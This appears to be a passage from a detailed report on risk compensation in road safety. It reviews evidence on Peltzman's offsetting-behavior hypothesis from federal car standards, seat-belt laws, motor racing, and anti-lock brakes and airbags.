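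Economists who reexamined the national figures in the 1980s mostly disagreed with Peltzman too. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that his result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. Their own analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. If the engineers were right about 11,000 lives a year, the standards would have saved roughly 100,000 over the decade if drivers had offset none of the gain, or somewhat fewer because older cars without the devices stayed in use for years. "Tens of thousands" could therefore mean that drivers offset much of the gain or hardly any of it.

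Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering benefits of the standards appeared to "swamp" it. They thought policy makers should ask how much offsetting occurs, since a small amount would hardly affect the case for the standards. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

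The four or five studies that count against Peltzman's are not independent of one another, because they all had to explain much the same history of American road deaths. A critic's model can also be as fragile as Peltzman's. Estimates from the early 1990s again showed offsetting large enough to matter, but they were imprecise and still depended on the mathematical form of the equation. Complete offset looks unlikely, because most of the alternatives to Peltzman's model don't produce it. The size of a partial offset is much less clear.

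### The problem of projecting a trend

Peltzman's method requires a good estimate of how the death rate would have moved after 1965 without the standards. There were 7.24 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1950, 5.06 in 1960, 5.30 in 1965 and 4.33 in 1972, according to federal statistics. The rate fell quickly in the 1950s, rose a little in the early 1960s and fell again once the standards came in, so the estimate depends heavily on which earlier years one treats as normal.

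The table starts from the 1965 rate and projects it forward using the trend from some earlier period. This method is much cruder than Peltzman's model because it leaves out all his variables except the trend. The last column uses the engineers' expected gain of one-sixth.

| Years used for the trend | Change per year | Projected rate for 1972 | Actual rate against projection | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
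| 1950–60 | −3.5 percent | 4.12 | 5 percent higher | 1.3 |
| 1950–65 | −2.1 percent | 4.58 | 5.5 percent lower | 0.7 |
| 1960–65 | +0.9 percent | 5.66 | 23 percent lower | −0.4 |

The same deaths in 1972 can make the standards look harmful, mildly useful or better than the engineers had promised, even though the cars and drivers are the same in every row.

Peltzman's other variables were supposed to explain why the death rate had stopped falling. One plausible reason is that the baby boomers had begun to drive, and his model included the proportion of young people. But he had only 19 yearly figures to estimate the effects of six variables, several of which rose steadily together. That makes it hard to tell, for example, how much of a change came from higher earnings and how much from whatever the trend represents. Two models can then fit the years before 1966 almost equally well but give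 very different predictions for the years after.

Figures from longer periods and other countries don't establish a normal rate of improvement. Maheshri and Winston put the average fall in the American death rate at 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, but that period includes more than forty years of federal standards. Rates in other countries vary too much to help. According to Science Serving Society, deaths per unit of distance fell by between 4 and 10 percent a year in 12 industrialized countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s.

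Direct comparisons between countries are no more reliable. Science Serving Society also reports that from 1960 to 1978 road deaths rose by 38 percent in the United States, 65 percent in Canada and 50 percent in Australia, but fell by 2 percent in Britain. The American total in 1978 would have been about 20 percent higher if deaths had followed Canada's trend and about 29 percent lower if they had followed Britain's. Traffic grew at different rates in these countries, and Canadians drove many of the same cars as Americans, so Canada can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the devices.

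Data from after 1973 are also hard to interpret, because the effect of the safety standards has to be separated from the effects of the oil crisis. In 1974, fuel was short and a national speed limit of 55 mph came into force. Road deaths fell by about 16 percent that year, roughly as much as engineers had expected from all the safety devices combined.

### Recent assessments

Public-health writers tend to treat the question as settled. *American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* says that the standards largely eliminated a peak in road deaths in the late 1960s. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* credits the standards of 1968 to 1984, together with later voluntary changes by manufacturers, with most of the fall in the death rate that came from changes to vehicles in the last third of the century. Neither uses a new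 model to estimate what would have happened without the standards, and the voluntary changes show that manufacturers also improved cars without being required to. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, goes further and calls Peltzman's results "since proven to be erroneous". His critics showed that his model was unreliable, which is a good reason not to believe its results, but they did not establish how much riskier driving offset the benefits of the standards.

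Maheshri and Winston are more sympathetic to Peltzman. Their 2026 paper criticizes the methods that road-safety researchers use but doesn't re-estimate his 1975 model. They object to crash tests because no one in them chooses how fast to drive, and to police reports because they omit every trip that ended safely. Researchers who base policy on such evidence, they write, "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident". Studies of this kind find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 percent, whereas studies of whole states or countries find about 10 percent. Maheshri and Winston attribute the gap largely to behavior and to differences between people who wear belts and people who don't. The comparison is rough because, as they acknowledge, the studies estimate different things.

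They prefer aggregate data, which is what Peltzman used, but accept it only where a policy varies for reasons unrelated to other influences on safety, as when states adopt a law at different times. The federal standards applied to new cars everywhere at once, so there was no unregulated state for comparison. By this reasoning, neither Peltzman nor his early critics could identify the effect of the standards from the national death rate alone. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) also objected that the effect of a policy can be hard to separate, in aggregate figures, from the characteristics of the people it affects most, so they used data on individual drivers instead.

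### What Peltzman has said since

In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper now, he would ask her to redo it. He still thought it had given a provocative answer to a good question. He recalled that the argument began when he asked a research assistant to estimate the benefit of the regulations and the assistant couldn't find one. They looked into why and came across the behavioral response.

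Peltzman's summary in the interview differs slightly from his 1975 article. In the interview, he said that the number of drivers killed had not changed, because there were more accidents but each was less harmful. In the article, he had found that regulation saved some occupants but increased the harm to pedestrians, which is a worse result for the standards because pedestrians are third parties.

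Many people have taken Peltzman to be against seat belts, a reading he calls "ridiculous". He says he has never told anyone not to wear one. His theory gives no reason to avoid them, because a driver who buckles up and drives as before keeps all the protection.

Peltzman studied rules that required manufacturers to install safety equipment, covering the steering column, windshield and brakes as well as seat belts. These rules are often confused with laws requiring people to wear belts. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety*, New York passed the first American belt-wearing law in 1984, nine years after his article appeared.

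## Seat-belt laws and motor racing

After New York, other states passed belt laws at different times over the next eleven years. Researchers could therefore compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, which Peltzman could not do with the federal car standards.

The laws also allow a simple test of risk compensation. If drivers take more risks once they buckle up, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car should rise as belt use rises. Deaths inside the car are harder to interpret, because they reflect both the belt's protection and any increase in crashes. The best studies of belt laws find no clear rise in deaths outside cars, but studies of racing find that drivers crash more in safer cars.

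### Belt laws in the American states

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, applied this test to all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They took death counts from a federal database of fatal crashes. They relied mainly on state surveys for belt use, in which observers stood at intersections in daylight, generally midweek, and recorded who was wearing a belt.

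Simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads or the weather are dangerous, and a state with rising deaths may start a campaign for belts. Belts would then seem linked to more deaths even if they saved lives and nobody drove differently.

Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. First, they compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as climate, and accounted for nationwide changes. Then they used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points under primary enforcement, where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 under secondary enforcement, where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else.

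The second step works only if states did not time their laws in response to road deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing depended on politics, because opponents objected mostly on grounds of individual rights and legislatures could take up only a few traffic bills in a session. They also found no sign that earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state would pass a law.

The table gives the change in deaths per mile when belt use rises by 1 percent.

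| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states directly | +0.11 percent | +0.16 percent |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.05 percent | −0.12 percent |
| Using only changes due to belt laws | −0.13 percent | −0.04 percent |

In the first row, belts seem to increase deaths both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why some earlier researchers concluded that belted drivers were more dangerous. In the last row, belts reduce deaths inside cars, and the effect on people outside cars is too small to distinguish from zero. They found much the same for pedestrians alone and for the number of accidents in 17 states.

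But the estimate for people outside cars is imprecise. For a law that raises belt use from 31 percent (the average just before states passed their laws) to 53 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 14 percent fall in deaths outside cars to an 11 percent rise. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, as crash tests suggested, drivers would need to have about 13 percent more serious crashes to cancel the whole benefit. The estimate therefore barely rules out a complete offset, and it doesn't rule out a partial one.

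One result looks like offsetting. In states that had primary enforcement from the start, deaths outside cars rose by about 9 percent after the law. Cohen and Einav call this a puzzle, but doubt that belts were responsible. The increase disappeared when they measured absolute changes in the death rate instead of percentage changes. Only eight states began with primary enforcement, and some were small, so a few extra deaths could produce a large percentage increase.

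Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study with data up to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most versions of the analysis again showed no clear change in deaths outside cars, and the puzzling increase was no longer statistically significant. But when they gave larger states more weight, three versions out of four showed a rise in deaths outside cars in states that switched to primary enforcement. The rise was about 14 percent in the data up to 1997. The fourth version, which ran to 2019, showed a rise of about 3 percent that could easily have been chance.

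### Why belts saved fewer lives than expected

The American government estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If riskier driving caused the entire shortfall, it would offset about 50 to 70 percent of the savings the government expected.

Differences between drivers may instead explain some of the shortfall. Earlier studies had found that careless drivers are less likely to wear belts. If a law mostly persuades careful people, who seldom crash, belt use will rise more at the surveyed intersections than among the people who crash. Each further rise in belt use should then save more lives than the last, because the most careless drivers would be the last to comply. Cohen and Einav looked for this pattern and did not find it, so differences between drivers may not explain the whole shortfall either.

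The shortfall is also smaller than Maheshri and Winston's contrast between 40 to 60 percent and about 10 percent suggests. Their 10 percent, like the 0.13 in the table, seems to be the effect of a proportional rise in belt use, whereas crash tests compare wearing a belt with not wearing one. For a comparison like the one in crash tests, Cohen and Einav's estimates imply that going from no belts to everyone wearing them would cut deaths in cars by about a quarter, which is well below 45 percent but much more than 10.

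### Other evidence on belts

*The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that most of these tests are indirect, because they infer how people drove from who died. In a more direct 1984 study, Adrian Lund and Paul Zador observed traffic in Newfoundland before and after the province's 1982 belt law, and compared it with traffic in Nova Scotia, which did not yet have one. They measured behavior such as speed and following distance, and found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers had begun to take more risks. A study like this can detect changes in driving that are too small to show up in deaths, but only in the behavior the observers measure.

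A 1991 study of New Jersey by Peter Asch and colleagues did find evidence of offsetting. The state's law took effect in March 1985 and raised belt use from 18 to 40 percent. According to Cohen and Einav, deaths per accident then fell, but the number of accidents rose significantly, as Peltzman's theory predicts. The study covered only one state and one law, so other reasons for the increase are hard to rule out. Accident counts are also less reliable than death counts, because police never hear about many minor crashes.

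Reviewers disagree about what studies like these show. One critical review judged the evidence for significant offsetting weak. It argued that people are not good at judging how much a new rule has changed their risk, and that researchers had not distinguished enough between types of regulation or driving. But Winston and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most tests of car safety policies had found offsetting, though these tests used state or national totals. Both could be right if many studies find some offsetting but few measure it well enough to show that it is large.

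### NASCAR

NASCAR runs the main stock-car racing series in the United States, and studying its races avoids many of the problems of studying ordinary roads. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) explains that the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory and drivers stay buckled in throughout a race. Russell Sobel, an economist who studied these races, said in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007) that he could see how the same drivers on the same tracks responded as their cars became safer.

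In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 to estimate that making the cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. Injuries still fell, according to the conclusion quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010).

If "10 percent safer" means a 10 percent lower chance of injury in each crash, and 2 percent more reckless driving means 2 percent more crashes, injuries fell by about 8 percent instead of 10. The offset share would be about 0.2.

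Safer cars might also have attracted bolder drivers, which would raise the number of crashes even if no individual drivers changed how they drove. Sobel and Nesbit therefore looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty. Building Speed reports that these men also had more accidents as the cars became safer. A change in the mix of drivers is therefore a less likely explanation, although the five were also getting older.

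Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), he found that a 10 percent improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent. By the same arithmetic, the offset share would be at most about 0.3. He also estimated that a head-and-neck restraint, energy-absorbing track walls and a safer car design had together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6 percent.

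*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examines the HANS device, a restraint that makes a driver's head and body move together in a crash. Without it, a violent crash can fracture the base of the skull, because the harness holds the body while the head keeps going. NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in 2001, the year its biggest star, Dale Earnhardt, died in a crash at Daytona. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, notes that Sobel and Nesbit's data ended before this change.

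Pope and Tollison compared races before and after the rule and found strong evidence of more accidents. They also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews. The neck restraint protects only the driver, so this is the same kind of third-party harm that researchers looked for among pedestrians.

The restraint's effect is hard to separate from other changes around the same time. Tracks began replacing concrete walls in 2002, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*. Earnhardt's death may also have frightened drivers into being more careful for a while. USA Today (2002) counted 14 percent fewer accidents and spinouts in the top series in 2002 than in 2001. By early 2006, there were more accidents than five years earlier (ABC News, *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR*, 2006). But the roughly 3,000 crashes in those five years caused fewer injuries and no deaths in competition, so drivers were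 much safer overall.

### Formula One

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, the racing study with the largest offset, covers Formula One, the international series for single-seat cars. It finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 1.

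The study also estimates that drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying if they crashed than to changes in overall safety. This fits Peltzman's argument, because a driver who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one.

The Formula One estimate of complete offset is probably less reliable than the NASCAR results. Formula One has few drivers, so there were few casualties even in a dangerous period, and a modest improvement could be hard to detect. NASCAR's thousands of crashes let researchers measure much smaller changes. The Formula One result also covers only the years up to 1973, so it doesn't show that later safety improvements were fully offset.

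### Why racing drivers might respond more

Racing drivers gain a lot from a little more speed. A driver who averages 1 percent more than a rival will finish a 500-mile race about five miles ahead. On an ordinary 10-mile trip, driving at 52 mph instead of 50 saves less than half a minute, and the driver may lose that at the next traffic light. Ordinary drivers also risk a fine for speeding and may find fast driving unpleasant.

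Racing drivers also compete directly, whereas ordinary drivers seldom lose anything when someone else arrives first. If one racing driver uses a safer car to attempt a tighter pass, the others have to take similar risks or lose places. They may all end up in more danger without anyone gaining an advantage.

Finally, racing drivers know how well their cars protect them, because they often see rivals walk away from wrecks. Ordinary drivers can't learn from personal experience how much a seat belt changes their risk of dying, because the risk is so small. In the years Cohen and Einav studied, roughly one person died in a car for every 60 million miles driven in America. Drivers can feel the belt, but they may not think about it again once they set off.

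In *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012) found more accidents in the races of NASCAR's end-of-season playoff, when the title was at stake. The cars were no safer in those races, so this is some evidence that a higher reward can increase risk-taking even without a new safety device. But the study doesn't directly test whether drivers respond more to a safety device when the reward is higher.

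The contrast with seat belts is also less certain than it appears, because Cohen and Einav's results don't show that ordinary drivers respond less than NASCAR drivers. If ordinary drivers responded as NASCAR drivers did in Sobel and Nesbit's study, a belt that cut the risk of death by 45 percent would lead each new wearer to have about 9 percent more crashes. If a law then led another 22 percent of drivers to wear belts, deaths outside cars would rise by only about 2 percent, which Cohen and Einav's test could not have detected. Their results do make it unlikely that ordinary drivers offset the whole benefit, as Formula One drivers apparently did.

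### What racing can't show

Racing gives good evidence that people can respond to better protection by taking more risks, but the size of the response may differ in other settings. Professional racing drivers probably enjoy risk more than most people, and those who are too cautious lose their jobs. An office worker driving home has different motives, and so does a mine owner deciding how many roof bolts to buy.

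Racing drivers are also experts who knowingly accept a danger. Their behavior reveals little about overreliance.

Race organizers have their own reasons to allow risky driving. *The demand for aggressive behavior in american stock car racing* (2011) finds that aggressive driving is a very important reason why people watch NASCAR on television. In ABC News' *The New NASCAR*, a NASCAR official said it was time to loosen the rules and "put the driving back in the driver's hands". If an organizer relaxes its rules because the cars have become safer, crashes may increase even if the drivers would not have chosen to take more risks. Researchers who only count crashes can't easily separate the effect of looser rules from that of drivers' own choices.

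Racing also can't show whether making a dangerous activity safer leads people to do more of it. A mine owner with a safety lamp could open another seam. A driver in a safer car can take corners faster but can't choose to race farther, because the organizers set the number of races and laps.

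## Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are meant to prevent crashes rather than protect people in them, as seat belts do. Better brakes also let a driver go faster or follow the car ahead more closely. As early as 1938, an article in the American Journal of Psychology argued that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer", because drivers soon learn how much less room they need to stop.

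When anti-lock brakes (ABS) came into use, taxi drivers in two cities drove less carefully with them, and American cars with ABS had about as many fatal crashes as cars without. But other explanations fit the crash records at least as well as risk compensation does.

### What the track tests promised

In an emergency, the average driver brakes so hard that the wheels lock. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) explains that a car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and a car with locked rear wheels can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing hard on the pedal.

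Between 1988 and 1991, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested 14 vehicles on a track in Ohio with their anti-lock brakes (ABS) switched on and off. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on. With it off, vehicles swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. Drivers with ABS could also steer around a curve or change lanes while braking as hard as possible.

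ABS helped less with stopping distances, typically shortening them by 5 percent on dry concrete and 14 percent on ordinary wet roads. On gravel it lengthened them by 28 percent, because locked wheels push up a heap of gravel that helps stop the car.

A 1986 German study used past crashes of cars without ABS to predict that fitting it to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. The crash data couldn't show how people would drive with ABS. The track tests had a similar weakness because the drivers were experts who knew to brake hard and steer gently.

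### The Munich taxis

The best-known test on real roads began in Munich in 1981. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS, so that bold drivers could not choose ABS for themselves. They were testing the theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that ABS will not reduce accidents in the long run.

From 1981 to 1983, the taxis with ABS and those without had about the same accident rate. Gerald Wilde, who cites the study in support of his theory, gives a total of 747 accidents and says the rate was slightly higher with ABS, but that chance could explain the difference. He also says that taxis with ABS had somewhat fewer accidents that were their own drivers' fault and more that were not.

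In 1985 and 1986 the researchers recorded how the taxis accelerated, asked drivers about their attitudes and had observers ride as passengers. Wilde reports that drivers with ABS took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more conflicts with other traffic. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers might be losing the benefit of the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions, which is overreliance.

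The study's 747 accidents are too few to show that drivers had offset the whole benefit of ABS, though Pfafferott thinks risk compensation explains the result well. Even if half the taxis had ABS, which would give the most precise comparison, chance alone could easily make the two accident rates differ by up to 14 percent. If ABS had really cut accidents by 10 percent, a study of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The slightly higher rate with ABS makes a 15 percent reduction unlikely, but a 5 percent reduction is quite possible.

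The true benefit may have been smaller still. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors models that first had ABS in 1992. He corrected for the general difference between the two model years and estimated that ABS reduced crashes on wet roads by about 10 percent. If a fifth of crashes happen on wet roads and ABS makes no difference on dry ones, the overall reduction is about 2 percent. Evans points out that the Munich study was too small to detect such an effect, since doing so reliably would have taken nearly 80,000 accidents.

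Better brakes can also cause some accidents without any change in how people drive. In Evans's data, cars with ABS were about 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but about 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is uncertain but plausible, because a car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit by a car behind it that can't. This could explain some of the accidents in Munich that were not the taxi driver's fault.

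Evans thinks ABS still reduced harm in Munich, because the accidents it seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. Wilde, however, says that severity did not depend on whether a vehicle had ABS.

### Following distances in Oslo

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared drivers' responses to the two devices in Norway. The researchers expected drivers to respond more to anti-lock brakes (ABS), which are meant to prevent accidents, than to airbags, which only reduce injuries. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Drivers with ABS left significantly less time between themselves and the vehicle ahead. Drivers responded less to airbags, as expected.

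ABS was not linked to speed, but the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes less often and were less likely to wear seat belts. Those differences may have come from the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars.

The researchers did not assign the taxis at random, so drivers who liked to follow closely might have been more likely to have ABS. But together with the observations in Munich, the study is good evidence that some drivers take less care when they have ABS. These drivers may also have misunderstood ABS. It shortens a stop on dry concrete by only about 5 percent and doesn't improve the driver's reaction time, so it gives little reason to follow more closely.

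### American crash records

ABS became common in American cars in the early 1990s, but the first insurance figures showed little benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared the same seven General Motors models that Evans used and found little or no difference in collision claims. A Canadian study found 9 percent fewer claims for cars with ABS, but the average claim was 10 percent larger, so the total cost hardly changed.

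NHTSA then studied fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. It had no record of how far each car had traveled, so it compared crashes that ABS might affect with crashes that it probably didn't. In the last two model years before particular cars got ABS, there were 431 fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road, and 1,021 cars were in fatal collisions with other vehicles on dry roads. In the first two model years with ABS, the figures were 463 and 858. The ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.54, or by 28 percent.

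The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a 28 percent increase, using data on fatal crashes from 1993 to 1995. Charles Farmer's 2001 update found that the same models no longer had significantly more of these crashes, and many safety experts concluded that the problem had gone away. Kahane and Dang warn that the update did not justify this conclusion, because its estimates were based on few crashes and still pointed to an increase.

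Their own evaluation for NHTSA used data on crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table compares it with the agency's first study of cars, which used slightly different categories.

| Type of fatal crash | Effect of ABS, 1989–93 | Effect of ABS, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | up 28 percent | up 9 percent |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | down 27 percent | down 13 percent |
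| Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads | down 24 percent | down 12 percent |
| All fatal crashes | about none | down 1 percent |

The 1 percent reduction in the last row is too small to distinguish from zero. ABS did reduce crashes of all kinds, most of them not fatal, by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks and vans. It reduced crashes with injuries by about the same amount.

If the German forecast of 10 to 15 percent was right, 40 to 60 percent of the expected gain did not appear for injury crashes, and at least 90 percent did not appear for fatal ones. If changed driving caused the whole shortfall, it offset those shares of the gain. But the forecast may have been too optimistic about the brakes.

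The pattern also differs from the one Peltzman reported for the car safety standards, where occupant deaths fell and pedestrian deaths rose. With ABS, pedestrian deaths seem to have fallen, while more occupants died in cars that ran off the road. This does not rule out riskier driving, because better brakes protect pedestrians directly. The pedestrian result is a little odd, because Kahane and Dang found no reduction in pedestrian deaths on slippery roads, where ABS should help most.

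### The British survey

No popular British car had gone straight from having no ABS to having it as standard, so researchers in Britain could not compare successive model years. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) instead sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars. About 21,000 replied, reporting 1,684 accidents over the previous year.

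Drivers with ABS reported about 10 percent fewer accidents, but they also differed from other drivers. They were more often middle-aged men, for example, and drove farther. After allowing for such differences, Broughton and Baughan estimated these effects:

| Drivers | Change in accidents with ABS | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men up to 55 | down 16 percent | down 28 to down 1 |
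| Men over 55 | up 10 percent | down 11 to up 36 |
| Women | up 18 percent | down 1 to up 40 |
| All drivers | down 3 percent | down 12 to up 7 |

Older men with ABS had an estimated 150 percent more accidents that injured someone than older men without it. But only 198 accidents in the whole survey injured someone, and the increase could have been as small as 25 percent.

Younger men were the only group that clearly benefited from ABS, though one would expect them to do worst with it if it mainly encouraged risky driving. Broughton and Baughan suggest that they may press the pedal harder or notice an emergency sooner. They also knew more about ABS. In each group, drivers with ABS who understood it better reported fewer accidents, but even the best-informed older men did worse than men their age without it.

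The survey has weaknesses. Only 26 percent of owners replied, and a sixth of those did not say whether their car had ABS. It also relied on owners to report their own accidents, so it missed any in which the owner died.

### Drivers in Washington State

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers as they changed cars. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State and matched their answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes.

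Careful people may be more likely to buy safe cars, which would make the devices look more effective than they are. Winston and colleagues therefore estimated the choice of car and the chance of an accident together. To separate the two, they used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. They assumed that these affected what people bought but were not directly connected to their accidents. That assumption is doubtful for previous ownership, since someone who has repeatedly bought cars with airbags may be unusually careful.

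A study reported by Purdue News in 2006 found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers were using the extra safety to get places faster, which cancelled the devices' modest benefit.

The data are too limited to support either conclusion. Only 16 of the accidents caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a substantial increase. NHTSA had expected early airbags to reduce injuries by 20 percent and deaths by up to 40 percent. The best estimate gives an offset share of 0 if the expected reduction is 20 percent, and 0.5 if it is 40 percent. Winston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they could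 not rule out a partial or complete offset. They also could not rule out that there was no offset.

They also had no measurements of how people drove, so they inferred riskier driving from the lack of a clear benefit. An earlier study found that injury claims rose when car models got airbags, but later researchers questioned whether rental cars had distorted the result.

### Other explanations for the crashes

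Cars with ABS ran off the road more often. Whether or not drivers had become bolder, they may have been using the brakes wrongly. People had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which stops ABS from working properly, and some took their foot off when the pedal began to vibrate. In 1995 NHTSA, insurers and manufacturers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in these crashes then became much smaller, as one would expect if ignorance had caused it.

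Harless and Hoffer found in 2002 that the early problem was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11 percent fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the excess among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer suggested that these drivers had taken longer to learn how to use the brakes. Risk compensation is a weaker explanation for such a rapid change, because it should grow as people come to trust their brakes. But overreliance could fade quickly if drivers learned that ABS did less than they had thought.

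But people who pump the brake pedal should also hit more cars in front of them, and ABS reduced those collisions from the start. If drivers had learned to brake properly, the benefits of ABS should have grown. Instead, the estimated benefits shrank by about half, although differences in method may account for some of that.

A second possibility is that people steer too sharply in an emergency. A panicking driver who brakes hard and wrenches the wheel slides straight on without ABS, but with it the car turns, perhaps off the road. The car may also begin to slide sideways, because tires already braking hard on a wet road have little grip left for steering. The crash data fit this explanation well. In Kahane and Dang's figures for cars, fatal side impacts with fixed objects rose by 30 percent with ABS, and by 85 percent on wet, snowy or icy roads. Cars usually hit things sideways after the driver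 has lost control. Sharp steering would also explain why drivers with ABS collided less with other vehicles, since some of them would have steered around the other car and then left the road.

NHTSA looked for this behavior in a driving simulator and by tracking volunteers on real roads, but found little evidence of it, and equally little that ABS made drivers more aggressive. Kahane and Dang say they still have no convincing explanation.

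Differences between buyers are a less likely cause, because most of the American studies compared the same models just before and after they got ABS. Some of those models may also have become more powerful or gained a sportier image. Kahane and Dang checked four groups of cars, including models that had stopped offering ABS as standard. All four had more run-off-road crashes on slippery roads with ABS than without it. A change in image could hardly explain this result both in models that gained ABS and in models that dropped it.

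Higher speed could also explain why cars left the road. Evans, who worked for General Motors, asked a few hundred people whether ABS had changed how they drove. Nobody was confident that they had ever driven slower because of it, but many said they sometimes drove faster. Evans himself drove faster on slushy roads. He also found that in Oregon, owners of General Motors models with ABS had about 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to other offenses, than owners of the versions without it. However, the cars with ABS were a year newer, and some owners may have been driving a different car when the police stopped them. Evans treats the result as a reason for further research.

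Some people told Evans that they would not have gone out in bad weather without ABS. Crash rates per mile would not show this extra driving, which Evans counts as a benefit to the driver.

### Electronic stability control and motorcycle ABS

If sideways slides are the main problem, a device that corrects them should do much better. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. When the car starts to slide, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to correct its direction. Unlike ABS, which works only while the driver is braking, stability control can act before the driver notices the danger.

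NHTSA estimated in 2007 that adding stability control to vehicles with ABS reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent in cars and 70 percent in light trucks and vans. The reductions in all fatal crashes were 14 and 28 percent. The agency's 2011 update put the overall reduction at roughly a fifth for both kinds of vehicle. In 1996 NHTSA had shelved plans to require ABS, but it made stability control compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2011. In practice this also put ABS on all of them, because stability control uses the same parts.

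Motorcycle ABS also seems to work well. A motorcycle can easily fall over when a wheel locks, so a rider without ABS has good reason to brake timidly. The German *Cost-benefit analysis for ABS of motorcycles* predicted a large benefit and reported that motorcyclists' deaths had stayed level since 1991, while car occupants' deaths had more than halved. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since found that motorcycles with ABS have roughly a fifth fewer fatal crashes than the same models without it. Riders who pay extra for ABS may be more careful than those who don't, which would exaggerate the benefit.

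### Do drivers offset only what they notice?

A popular explanation for these differences is that drivers offset the benefits of a device only if they notice it. The OECD's expert group proposed a similar explanation in 1990. According to Pfafferott, the group thought drivers were more likely to adapt when they could perceive a device's effect or knew about it, got immediate feedback and felt safer. A device that let them drive in new ways, such as at higher speeds, would add to the danger. The group considered adaptation proven for ABS but not for seat belts.

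Fred Mannering, who co-wrote the Washington State study, owned a 1969 MG sports car as well as a modern car. He told Purdue News that in the MG he took special care not to follow closely or accelerate quickly on slick roads. He noticed the difference because he drove both cars, and someone who owns only a modern car has no such reminder.

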